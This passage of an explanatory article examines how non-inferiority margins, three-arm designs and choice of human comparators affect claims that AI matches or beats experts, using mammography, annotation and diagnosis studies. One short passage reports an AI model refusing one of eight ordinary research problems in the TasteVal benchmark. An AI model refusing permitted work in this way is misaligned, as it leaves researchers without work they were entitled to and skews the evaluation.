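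The trial's best single estimate is a ratio of 0.88, or 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI arm had 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about two trials out of five (p = 0.41). The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls the reduction "nonsignificant in the noninferiority design". The design does not explain the lack of significance, because the trial also had superiority as a secondary hypothesis and the data did not support it.

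The interim report has a similar problem. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a ratio of 1.2 with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.5 (p = 0.052). Lång and colleagues describe this in one place as 20% more cancers and in another as a "similar" detection rate. Strictly, the data established neither an increase nor similarity, but they did show that the detection rate with AI was well above the trial's safety limit of 3 per 1,000.

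The evidence of an advantage is better for a secondary outcome. Screening caught 80.5% of all cancers in the AI arm and 73.8% in the control arm, a significant difference (p = 0.031), and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women in both. Most of the gain comes from finding more cancers at screening, 338 in the AI arm against 262 in the control arm, while the number missed differed by only 11.

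MASAI did not compare an AI with radiologists either, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both arms. The AI mostly replaced the second reader, and it helped the first by giving a risk score and marking suspicious spots. The trial supports the claim that one radiologist with this AI, or two for the riskiest tenth of mammograms, will miss at most 20% more cancers than two radiologists without it. Gommers, quoted by ecancer, said that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

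### Tests for replacing human annotators

In another field, data annotation, researchers do use non-inferiority tests to decide whether an AI can replace people. Much research depends on annotators, who label data by judging, for example, whether a message is abusive or how good a summary is. Language models can do this faster and more cheaply. Often there is no answer key, so researchers can check a model's labels only by comparing them with people's, and people disagree with each other.

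Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure for this situation. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the model. The researchers then set aside one annotator and check, item by item, whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining people. Let ρ_f be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and ρ_h the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. (Ties count towards both.) The model "wins" against this annotator if a paired t-test shows that

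ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

The researchers repeat this for every annotator and correct for running several tests. If the model beats at least half of the annotators, it passes and may replace human annotators. With three annotators, it has to beat two. On nine of the ten datasets in the paper, at least one of six models passed.

Calderon and colleagues reason that a model saves money and effort, so researchers should accept it even if its labels are slightly worse. The term ε sets how much worse the labels can be while the model still "wins", which in effect makes it a non-inferiority margin. They recommend an ε of 0.10 for crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay), 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.20 for experts.

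The test is therefore most lenient towards the model where human judgement is most expensive, which is often where mistakes matter most. Suppose an annotator agrees with the others better than the model does on 18 of 100 items, the model does better on 10, and they tie on 72. Then ρ_h is 0.90 and ρ_f is 0.82, a shortfall of 0.08. The model fails if the annotators are crowd workers, because the data cannot rule out a shortfall of 0.10, but it passes on the same labels if they are experts. Saving money is a good reason to accept some loss of quality, but it doesn't show how much loss is acceptable in the research.

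The procedure also needs the same people to label all the items, which is often impractical. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a variant published in November and also co-written by Calderon, removes this requirement. It works with panels instead of individuals. The computer repeatedly draws a random sample of the items and, for each item, three of its human labels. It measures how well the labels agree across the sample, then replaces one label per item with the model's and measures again. The score is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

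If R_h is the agreement among people and R_m the agreement on the mixed panel, the model passes when the data show, with a one-sided error of 5%, that

R_m > R_h − 0.1 × (1 − R_h)

1 − R_h measures how much people disagree, so the model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. This is again an allowance for cost, but it depends on the task instead of the annotators' status. The mixed panel's agreement may fall to 0.56 where human agreement is 0.60, and to 0.89 where it is 0.90. The allowance grows as people agree less, which is a weakness of this rule. In simulations, a model that gave random labels began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

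They chose 10% by simulating annotators whose true error rates they knew. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. On one real dataset, of labelled photographs with an answer key, the test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

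Across 20 datasets, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings. Letting each model use the best of up to five prompting methods raises the number to 95, but also gives it several chances to pass on the same data. The results depended heavily on the task. Every model could stand in for a person in rating restaurant reviews, but none could in judging how persuasive a text was. In 12 of the 71 passes, the model slightly lowered the agreement but stayed within the allowance. In four other cases, the model matched or raised the agreement but failed because the estimate was too uncertain.

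In most research, a model that makes labels more consistent is welcome, and it can pass a non-inferiority test. But some researchers study the disagreement itself, for example how differently people judge what is offensive. A model that always gives the majority's answer would hide what they want to measure. For these researchers, Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence test, which a model passes only if it neither raises nor lowers agreement by more than the allowance. With the same 10% allowance, 98% of the more accurate models in the simulations passed the non-inferiority test, but only 3% passed the equivalence test. So failing the equivalence test doesn't show that a model is worse than people, only that it wasn't shown to be like them. The equivalence test also needs many more items. Even with an allowance of 12.5%, models exactly as accurate as the simulated people passed only 7%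 of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300.

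## Setting the margin and checking that the test can detect a difference

The result of a non-inferiority test depends on its margin, and researchers have chosen margins in very different ways. EchoNet's team justified its margin by the variation between human readings, MASAI's team weighed extra cancers against the reading saved, and Calderon and colleagues based theirs on the status of the annotators. Drug regulators start by estimating how much the older treatment helps.

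### M1 and M2

The FDA distinguishes two margins. M1 is the older drug's whole effect compared with no treatment, so a new drug that falls short of the older one by M1 has no effect. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept. It cannot exceed M1 and is usually smaller, because patients who could have had an effective drug should not lose most of its benefit. If the older drug cures 40% of patients and a placebo 30%, M1 is 10 percentage points. If the new drug must keep at least half of that effect, M2 is 5 points.

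M1 comes from past trials, which may have overstated the older drug's effect by chance, so regulators normally set it at the cautious end of the confidence interval. Streptokinase, which dissolves clots after a heart attack, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points in the pooled trials, with a 95% lower limit of 2.1. The FDA used 2.1 as M1 and decided that a new drug could lose at most half of that benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. It approved reteplase after a trial ruled out an increase in the death rate larger than M2.

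FDA is stricter about M1 than about M2 because M1 is an estimate of a fact and M2 is a judgement. It would rarely accept a new drug whose confidence interval reaches M1, because the drug may have no effect. But if the plan was to show that the new drug keeps at least 50% of the older drug's effect, and the trial shows only that it keeps at least 48%, FDA may still accept it.

### What "no treatment" means for AI

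A comparison of AI with people needs an equivalent of the placebo, a floor that shows how well one can do without the skill in question. Guessing is the simplest floor, and researchers can calculate its expected score exactly on a multiple-choice test, but few people would choose guessing as their alternative to an expert. Untrained people make a better floor for claims about expertise, since the gap between them and the experts is what training adds. A weak AI model costs much less to test than either group of people, and its score helps show whether the test can separate good systems from poor ones. If experts score 85%, untrained people 65% and guessing 25%, then M1, the experts' lead over the floor, is 20 points with untrained people as the floor and 60 with guessing.

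Margins are most likely to mislead on very hard tests. Suppose that each question has four options and experts get 35% right. Guessing scores 25%, so M1, the experts' whole advantage over guessing, is 10 points. A 10-point margin is common in antibiotic trials, where the drugs have large effects, but here it would equal M1, and an AI with a true score of 26% would count as "no worse" than the experts. A study of ordinary size can produce such a result. If an AI scores 28% on 2,000 questions and experts score 35% on another 2,000, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to −4.1 points. The AI is non-inferior by the 10-point margin, though it beats guessing by only three points.

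The cautious estimate of M1 may be even smaller. If the experts' 35% comes from 500 answers, the lower limit of their lead over guessing is 5.8 points, and a margin that keeps half of it is 2.9 points.

On an easier test, taking a fixed fraction of M1 can be far too lenient. If experts score 85% and guessing scores 25%, half of M1 is 30 points, so an AI that gets 56% right could pass. The European Medicines Agency warns that a drug's large effect does not make it acceptable for patients to lose a large part of it. M1 therefore only sets an upper limit on the margin, M2, and researchers still have to justify M2 by what losing that many correct answers would mean for the people who rely on them.

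### Adding a third arm

Researchers can also measure the floor within the study by adding a third arm. The European Medicines Agency calls this the scientifically ideal design, but it is often hard to justify in medicine because some patients must take a placebo when an effective drug exists. Comparisons of AI with people seldom have this difficulty, because nobody is harmed when a novice reads a stored scan or a weak model answers an exam question.

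With three arms, the AI has to keep a set share of the experts' advantage over the floor. If p_F is the success rate of the floor and θ the share to keep, the claim to establish is

p_A − p_F > θ × (p_H − p_F)

*The assessment and planning of non-inferiority trials for retention of effect hypotheses* (Mielke and Munk, 2009) gives a general method for testing this condition. The condition can also be written as p_A > θp_H + (1 − θ)p_F, which puts the AI's pass mark between the floor and the experts. At θ = 0 the AI only has to beat the floor, and at θ = 1 it has to beat the experts.

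On the hard test, with guessing at 25% and experts at 35%, an AI that must keep half of the advantage has to exceed 30%, and one that must keep 80% has to exceed 33%. The AI that scored 28% now fails. Suppose another AI scores 34% on 2,000 questions. It is 4 points above the first pass mark, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 6.3, so it has kept at least half. It is only 1 point above the second, with an interval from −1.7 to 3.7, so the data do not show that it has kept 80%. (These intervals include the uncertainty in the experts' score, on which the pass mark depends.)

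A stricter test needs more data. If an AI is exactly as good as the experts, about 480 questions per arm would give it a 90% chance of passing with the 10-point margin. Showing that it keeps half of the experts' advantage over guessing takes about 1,200 questions per arm, and showing that it keeps 80% takes about 9,800. These figures assume that guessing is the floor, so researchers don't need to measure it. If they do need to measure the floor, it can be the smallest arm. As a rule of thumb, Mielke and Munk recommend sizes in the ratio 1 : θ : (1 − θ) for the new treatment, the comparator and the placebo. At θ = 0.8, for every 1,000 tasks the AI attempts, the experts would attempt 800 and the floor arm 200.

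A sound trial must also show that the comparator works. *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials* (Tang, Yu and Tang, 2014) follows earlier statisticians in requiring that the new treatment beat the placebo, that it be non-inferior to the comparator, and that the comparator beat the placebo by more than the margin.

One of Mielke and Munk's examples shows why the comparator's own result matters. In a trial of drugs for depression, 29.5% of patients recovered on a placebo, 36.9% on paroxetine, the established drug, and 50.0% on duloxetine, the new one. Each group had fewer than 90 patients. By the usual approximation, duloxetine beat the placebo by 20.5 points, with an interval from 6.2 to 34.7. Paroxetine beat it by 7.4 points, with an interval from −6.7 to 21.4, so the trial did not show that paroxetine worked. Without the placebo group, the trial could have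 shown only that duloxetine did about as well as, or better than, a drug that may have done nothing for these patients.

Statisticians disagree about what to conclude in such a case. Some require only that the new drug beat the placebo, since it should not be rejected because the comparator failed. Scharpenberg and Brannath (2023), in *Simultaneous confidence intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design*, object that a non-inferiority claim is meaningless unless the comparator is effective enough. Both points apply to AI. If an AI beats novices on a test where experts do not, it has shown some ability, but being "as good as an expert" on that test does not indicate a high level of skill.

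### Assay sensitivity

The depression trial may have lacked assay sensitivity, the ability to show a difference when a real one exists. Two arms can score alike because they are equally good or because the test can't detect the difference between them.

A test that is too easy can hide a real difference. If both sides answer three quarters of the questions perfectly, a 16-point gap on the rest shrinks to 4 points overall, which fits inside a 5-point margin. A test can also hide a difference by being so hard that both sides mostly guess. Errors in the answer key shrink the gap too, because on a wrongly keyed question the side that knows the true answer gets no mark, while a side that guesses among four options gets one a quarter of the time. Noisy grading can have the same effect. If experts are right on 80% of tasks and an AI on 65%, but graders mark one answer in five wrongly, whichever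 side gave it, the measured scores are 68% and 59%, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 9.

Sloppy work, such as poor measurement or patients who don't take their assigned drug, makes it harder to show that a treatment is superior, so researchers running a superiority trial have a reason to avoid it. FDA warns that in a non-inferiority trial, the same faults can make an inferior drug look acceptable. Participants may also switch to the other arm's treatment, as when someone in the human arm secretly consults a chatbot. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if only 10% of participants switch, the chance of a false finding of non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

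The best safeguard is to include something the test should detect. Ferrara (2026) did this in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a study of AI alone. He altered the internal computations of eight language models and asked them whether anything had changed. The score was the chance that a model rated an altered run as more suspicious than an unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models averaged about 0.5007. To show that his method could have detected a real ability, Ferrara trained a model to report such changes and tested it the same way. It correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones.

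A model with a perfect score shows that the method can detect a very large effect, but not that it can detect a small one. For small effects, the evidence is the precision of the estimate. Ferrara reports this as an equivalence bound, with the models' advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. The yes-or-no measure still missed a difference in one model, which gave the same answer every time but whose stated confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with a score of 0.647. The European Medicines Agency recommends graded measures over yes-or-no ones in equivalence trials because they are more sensitive to differences.

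In a comparison of AI with people, novices or a weak model can serve both as the floor and as a check that the test can detect a difference. If the test cannot separate them from the experts, a tie between the experts and a strong AI is not informative. Researchers can check the graders separately by mixing in some answers they know to be wrong.

### When people's performance changes

A study with only two arms has to take M1 from earlier studies, so it relies on constancy, the assumption that the comparator performs now as it did then. That assumption often fails in medicine. Trials established the benefit of ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drugs, when patients took few other medicines for heart failure. Patients now take several more, and the FDA says nobody knows whether the old benefit remains.

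Suppose that experts once scored 85% on a set of tasks and untrained people scored 65%. M1 is 20 points, and researchers settle on a margin of 10. A new study then recruits experts who are less careful or less well paid, and they score 72%. An AI that scores 64% is within 10 points of them and will pass if there are enough tasks, even though it scores lower than untrained people did. The new study has no untrained group for comparison, but the experts' fall from 85% to 72% should warn the researchers that something is wrong. The European Medicines Agency expects companies to check the comparator's results against those of past trials, and says that the planned margin may no longer be appropriate if they differ.

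The untrained people's score can also change. If they now look things up with AI and score 80%, while the experts still score 85%, M1 shrinks from 20 points to 5, so the old margin of 10 is too large.

Setting the margin as a ratio instead of a difference sometimes helps. As hospital care improved, fewer heart attack patients died even on a placebo, so a drug that prevented the same proportion of deaths saved fewer lives per hundred patients. The FDA therefore based later margins for clot-dissolving drugs on the ratio of death rates. Error rates may behave similarly. Suppose experts make half as many errors as novices, 20% against 40% on a hard test and 4% against 8% on an easy one. A margin of 10 percentage points would keep half of the experts' advantage on the hard test, but on the easy one it would allow the AI an error rate of up to 14%, well above the novices' 8%. If the AI may instead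 make at most 1.5 times as many errors as the experts, the limits are 30% and 6%, halfway between experts and novices on both tests. This works only if the ratio of novices' errors to experts' errors is stable across tests, which researchers would have to check.

### Drift from one system to the next

Margins can also fail when they are applied repeatedly. Suppose that people succeed on 80% of tasks, and a firm replaces them with an AI that succeeds on 76%, which is within its margin of 5 percentage points. A year later, the firm compares a cheaper system with the first AI and accepts another loss of 4 points. After five such steps, each within the margin, the success rate is 60%. In medicine this is called bio-creep. *Clinical Equivalence and Non-Inferiority* (Mahon, Chambers and Taylor, 2020) describes the end point of bio-creep as a standard treatment that is no better than a placebo,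 even though effective treatments exist.

To find out how likely this is, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated long series of drug trials. The first trial in each series compared a drug with a placebo. The next ten each compared a new drug with an approved one, and the new drug had to keep half of the approved drug's effect. As long as constancy held, an ineffective drug won approval in at most 6% of the series, and in most settings in fewer than 1%. When the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily from trial to trial, the figure reached 16.3%. The average quality of the new drugs also mattered. In one setting, no ineffective drug won approval when that average stayed fixed, but one did in 23% of the series when new drugs tended to be slightly weaker than the current standard.

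Some features of AI make drift more likely than these simulations suggest. Everson-Stewart and Emerson mostly used the approved drug with the best estimated effect as the comparator, but a firm that wants to save money may compare each system with the cheap one it already has. Developers also often build a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which resembles the simulated setting with slightly weaker drugs. Small studies offer some protection because they can seldom prove that a loss of 4 points is less than 5. A study would need about 36,000 tasks per arm to have a 90% chance of passing the first system in the example. That is hardly ever affordable with people in one arm, but it may be when both arms are AI systems and a program marks the answers.

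Two remedies from medicine are easy to apply to AI. *A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins on the original placebo-controlled data instead of the latest head-to-head trial. In the example, the firm would compare every system with the people's 80%, and the second AI, at 72%, would fail. The other remedy is to test all the versions together, as *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* proposes for finding how far doctors can shorten a course of treatment. Firms that keep their old systems and the people's original answers can do both if the tasks still resemble the current work.

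### Who decides how much loss is acceptable

Many statisticians object that M2 is a value judgement presented as a technical quantity. In its comments on FDA's 2010 draft guidance, EFSPI (2025), a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, called the choice of fraction subjective and proposed that ruling out M1 should be enough. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the final version lacks the new definition companies wanted.

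Current practice partly supports the objection. FDA admits that trials usually aim to keep 50% of the effect partly because keeping more would require impractically large trials. *Non-inferiority Clinical Trials*, by Sidi, Stockton and Harel, cites five reviews in which only 23% to 46% of published trials gave any justification for their margin. But EFSPI's solution would not help anyone who wants to replace experts with AI. Ruling out M1 shows only that the AI is better than the floor, and people hire experts to do more than beat guessing. Someone therefore has to judge how much of the effect the AI must keep, and the practical issue is who makes that judgement and whether others can check it.

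Sidi and colleagues propose surveying a representative group of clinical experts and including the spread of their opinions in the analysis, so that disagreement about the margin makes non-inferiority harder to claim. This is better than asking one expert, but experts are an awkward choice for AI because their jobs may depend on the answer. The European Medicines Agency also suggests consulting patient representatives. Patients, clients and users are the ones harmed when an AI makes more mistakes, so they have a stronger claim to decide how many are acceptable.

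Researchers can also publish the tightest margin that their data support, which is the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, so that readers can apply their own standard. For example, MASAI's upper limit was 18% more interval cancers, so the trial did not rule out an unacceptable increase for a reader who would tolerate at most 10%. Researchers should still fix a margin in advance, because a team that chooses its margin after seeing the results can always find one that it passes. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages choosing it afterwards.

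Finally, researchers can weigh the loss a margin allows against stated gains. *Dose reduction and withdrawal strategy for TNF-inhibitors in psoriatic arthritis* describes a trial of reducing an expensive injected drug, with a wide margin of 20 percentage points. In an earlier study, about 60% of patients had reduced or stopped the drug. So even at the limit of the margin, three patients would be spared injections and side effects for every one who lost control of the disease. Stating this trade-off lets readers judge for themselves whether it is acceptable.

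Regulators differ on whether such gains justify a wider margin. The FDA allows one if the new drug has an important advantage, such as fewer serious side effects. In its draft, the European Medicines Agency does not accept advantages that a company merely assumes when planning the trial, and advises testing them as separate endpoints. The stricter rule suits AI better because savings in cost and time are easy to promise, and EchoNet and MASAI showed that they are also easy to measure.

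Gains in access make the margin harder to set, because the people who gain access are often not the people who lose accuracy. Suppose a clinic's specialists diagnose 1,000 patients a year and get 90% right, and an AI gets 86% right but lets the clinic see 1,500. The number of correct diagnoses rises from 900 to 1,290, but among the original 1,000 patients it falls by 40. A margin that the 500 new patients would accept may be too wide for the patients who already had a specialist.

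## Choosing the human comparator

Even a well-chosen margin can't make a comparison fair if the people in a study perform worse than they would at work. Drug researchers call this fault the under-dosed comparator. A company can make its new drug look better by comparing it with too small a dose of a rival drug, or with a form of the rival that the body hardly absorbs. Johansen and Gøtzsche described such a case in the medical journal JAMA in 1999. In trials comparing the antifungal drug fluconazole with an older one, amphotericin B, most patients in the amphotericin arm took their drug by mouth, although the gut absorbs very little of it. ICH's E10 guideline advises researchers to consider whether the drug that did worse was given at too low a dose.

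For a human comparator, the equivalent of a drug's dose is whatever the person needs to do the job properly, such as the right training, the usual tools and enough time. Researchers can under-dose an AI too, usually by running it in a way that no serious user would.

| | Faults that weaken the people | Faults that weaken the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Generalists work on cases that would normally go to specialists | The model is old or cheap |
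| Tools | No reference books, search engine or colleagues | No search, no way to run code, or no access to files that people can open |
| Time | A few minutes for work that usually takes hours | A tight limit on the length of its reasoning, or one attempt where people can revise |
| Interface | Doctors type to patients they would normally see | The AI has to click through software designed for people |
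| Motivation and instructions | Unpaid volunteers, or a fee that doesn't depend on quality | A bare prompt that leaves out what the graders reward |

A study may contain faults from both columns, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### MAI-DxO and the generalists

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has a language model play a panel of five doctors. For example, one keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and another argues against the leading diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which publishes them because they are difficult and instructive. Each test begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The AI or the physician then asks questions, orders tests and finally commits to one diagnosis. A separate language model gives out findings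 from the case file only on request, and another marks the diagnosis.

The human comparator was 21 physicians from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. They got 19.9% of diagnoses right on average, while the most accurate version of MAI-DxO got 85.5%. The physicians had no time limit and spent 11.8 minutes per case, but the researchers had asked them to finish as many cases as they could, which gave them a reason to work quickly.

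The physicians could not use search engines, language models or any other online source. Nori and colleagues gave three reasons. The published cases are online, so a physician could have looked up the answer. Some search engines show AI-written summaries, which might give hints. And the researchers wanted to measure the physicians' own diagnostic ability. The first is a good reason to ban search engines, but it doesn't apply to textbooks. The rule was formally equal because the AI could not search either. But a language model has already learnt from a vast amount of medical text, whereas doctors are used to looking up what they don't remember.

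Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the test denied physicians textbooks, colleagues and other core resources of modern medicine. Microsoft published a new version of the study in Science in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online references, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. The AI's score was therefore 3.8 times the physicians' score without references and 2.3 times their score with them. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) used the fairer comparison, with references, and reported that the tool was "more than twice as accurate".

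The physicians' specialty is a harder problem. Of the 21 in the 2025 study, 17 were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists. Nori and colleagues chose generalists because the cases cover so many fields, but acknowledged that in practice such doctors might refer the hardest cases to a specialist. The new version did not include specialist teams either. Matching each case to a specialist would hint at the diagnosis, since sending a case to an oncologist suggests cancer. A fairer design would let the generalist decide when to consult a specialist and whom to ask, and would include the cost of consultations.

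The new study also included more typical emergency department cases, which are closer to what a general physician sees. The AI scored 80% on these and physicians scored 47%. There is therefore strong evidence that MAI-DxO diagnoses written cases better than a generalist working alone, but the studies don't show how it compares with a hospital.

The 2025 study also under-dosed another comparator, the ordinary language models. MAI-DxO running on OpenAI's o3 model cut the cost of medical tests by about 70% compared with o3 alone, at a similar accuracy of about 80%. But the prompt for the models on their own was deliberately minimal, with instructions to ask enough questions and order enough tests but no mention of cost. MAI-DxO had a panel member whose role was to veto expensive tests of little value. Some of the saving may come from asking the model to save money, and testing o3 alone with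 a one-line instruction about cost would have shown how much.

### Doctors in a chat window

AMIE, a medical AI from Google, takes a patient's history by conversation. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025) compared it with 20 primary care physicians in 159 scenarios. Actors played the patients and consulted both AMIE and a physician by text chat, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialist doctors rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 criteria, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

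Google's researchers released two further studies in 2025 that used the same approach. In one, by Palepu and colleagues, AMIE and 21 primary care physicians managed 100 patients over several visits. AMIE's plans were non-inferior in overall quality, and its choices of treatments and tests were more precise than the physicians'. In the other, Saab and colleagues added photographs and documents to the chat. AMIE did better than 19 physicians on 29 of 32 general criteria and on seven of nine criteria about the images.

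Text chat suits a language model much better than it suits a doctor. Physicians can't hear or see the patient, and they must type what they would normally say. The cases also came without the medical records that doctors normally read first. Tu and colleagues acknowledged that this way of consulting is unfamiliar to clinicians. The format probably affects the ratings for empathy and clear explanation most, because a doctor in a hurry to type will omit kind remarks sooner than questions about symptoms such as chest pain.

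The effect on diagnosis seems smaller. Tu and colleagues also gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' chats, and it diagnosed about as accurately from those as from its own. So the physicians had collected enough information despite the chat interface, and AMIE made better use of it. A third arm, in which physicians consulted by video, would directly measure how much the chat interface reduced their performance.

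In an earlier study, a chatbot outscored physicians who had little reason to try hard. In 2023 Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions from a public forum on Reddit, each with a reply from a verified physician, and had ChatGPT answer the same questions. Health professionals who compared the replies preferred the chatbot's in 79% of their evaluations. They rated 45% of its replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with less than 5% of the physicians'.

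The chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. At 40 words a minute, typing 211 words takes more than five minutes and typing 52 takes just over one. The physicians were volunteers answering strangers and did not know that anyone would grade their empathy. Readers can also easily mistake a longer reply for a more caring one. The study supports the narrow claim that people who ask on such a forum would get fuller and kinder answers from a chatbot than from the doctors who happen to reply. To test whether doctors can write as well as a chatbot, researchers would have to pay the doctors for their time and tell them what makes a good reply.

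### Average, typical and best experts, and teams

"Better than experts" can refer to at least four comparators. The average expert's score is the experts' mean score, and the typical expert's is the median. These differ when a few people are far ahead. If five experts score 40, 45, 50, 80 and 85, the mean is 60 and the median is 50, so an AI that scores 55 beats the typical expert but scores below the average. The best expert sets a higher standard, and a team of experts may do better than any of its members.

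The best expert's score also depends on how many experts the researchers recruit. Suppose experts' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and an AI scores 70.

| Number of experts | Expected score of the best | Chance that the AI beats them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 84% |
| 2 | 65.6 | 71% |
| 3 | 68.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 71.6 | 42% |
| 10 | 75.4 | 18% |
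| 20 | 78.7 | 3% |

The AI is the same in every row and does better than 84% of experts, so the chance that it beats all n experts in a comparison is 0.84ⁿ. A claim that an AI beat "the best human" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people it was compared with.

Some of the best expert's lead is also luck. In Microsoft's 2025 study, the most accurate of the 21 physicians got 41% of diagnoses right, twice the average. Each physician completed about 36 cases. If every physician had a 20% chance of diagnosing each case correctly, the top scorer would still be expected to get about 33%. To estimate the best expert's true level, researchers can use half of the cases to identify that person and the other half to measure their score.

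*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares AI with the best expert attempt at each of eight problems. The problems test how well a researcher, human or AI, designs experiments in AI development and interprets the results. The researcher describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI, the same for everyone, writes and runs the code. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computation on a single processor and last up to 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and at least two experts attempted each problem.

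The main measure is the compute multiplier, the computation the expert needs to reach a given result divided by the computation the AI needs. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the AI reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was more efficient than the best expert.

With 24 experts and eight problems, the "best" human result on each problem is the best of about three. One more expert of the same kind would have had about a one in four chance of beating it. The comparison still favoured the humans, because Jaffe and Sherburn averaged the AI's six runs on each problem but kept only the best human attempt. It is therefore strong evidence that Opus 5.5 beats the typical expert at this kind of work, but much weaker evidence about how it compares with the leading people in the field.

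TasteVal avoided several of the faults in the left-hand column of the first table. The experts had research experience in the area of their problem and were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about it before they started. But they had to work through the AI coder without seeing its code. Jaffe and Sherburn found no sign that this arrangement held the models back, but it might still hinder people who are used to changing their own code.

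The AI's results are also incomplete, because Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight problems. The researchers treated this intercurrent event as missing data, so the multiplier applies only to problems that the model does not refuse.

Researchers leave out teams more often than any other comparator. *TasteBench* (2026), an unrelated study of food, measured the difference between a person and a group. Models predicted which of two products a panel of tasters would prefer, and the researchers checked how well individual tasters agreed with the rest of the panel. The median taster was right on 65.0% of pairs and the best model on 66.1%. But on a wider set of pairs, the same model was only as accurate as the pooled ratings of about two tasters. The researchers put the ceiling at about 82.5%, the rate at which rankings from two halves of the panel agreed. The model did slightly better than a typical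 taster but far worse than a large panel could.

Pooling judgments helps because people make different mistakes. If three doctors are each right on 70% of cases and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right on 78%. The gain shrinks if they tend to miss the same cases, but doctors from different specialties may miss different ones.

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft's announcement of the 2025 results, put MAI-DxO's accuracy at more than four times that of "a group of experienced physicians". Those physicians each worked alone and their accuracy was averaged, but a reader could easily think that they conferred. MAI-DxO, meanwhile, simulates a panel. The research paper behind the announcement raises the question of whether to compare such systems with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. The answer depends on what the AI would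 replace, which is an individual physician for a patient who would otherwise see one family doctor and a hospital team for a patient already in a teaching hospital.

### A few people and many cases

To save expert time, researchers often have a handful of people work through many cases. The large number of answers makes the confidence interval misleadingly narrow. Suppose four radiologists each read the same 500 scans and are right 80% of the time on average. If the researchers treat the 2,000 readings as independent, the 95% interval extends only 1.8 points either way. But the study sampled only four radiologists, and another four might be noticeably better or worse.

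Multi-reader, multi-case analysis, a standard method in radiology, corrects this by treating both the readers and the cases as samples. For r readers who all read the same c cases, the variance of the average score is roughly

σ_R²/r + σ_C²/c + σ_E²/(r × c)

where σ_R is the standard deviation of ability between readers, σ_C is that of difficulty between cases, and σ_E covers everything else, such as a moment of inattention. More cases reduce the second and third terms but leave the first unchanged.

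If the standard deviation is 6 points for the radiologists' abilities and about 24 for the scans' difficulty, the interval extends 6.4 points either way instead of 1.8. Doubling the number of scans to 1,000 only reduces this to 6.1, but doubling the number of radiologists to eight reduces it to 4.8. The true interval for four radiologists is wider than 6.4 points either way, because four people give a poor estimate of how much radiologists differ. If the AI reads the same scans, their difficulty affects both sides and partly cancels out of the comparison, but the differences between radiologists do not.

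A clinic that employs only these four radiologists can leave out the first term when comparing the AI with them, because its question is only about those four people. A company that advertises its AI as "better than radiologists" has to include it.

This correction helps in judging Carvalho and colleagues' other objection to Microsoft's study, that 21 physicians are too few for broad conclusions. The physicians made 764 diagnoses on 56 cases. If these are treated as independent, the interval around the physicians' average of 19.9% is about 3 points either way. If we guess a standard deviation of 8 points between physicians and 20 between cases, the interval widens to about 7 points either way. Both intervals are small compared with the AI's lead of more than 60 points, so 21 physicians were enough to show that generalists did far worse under these conditions, but recruiting 200 more generalists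 would not have shown how specialists perform.

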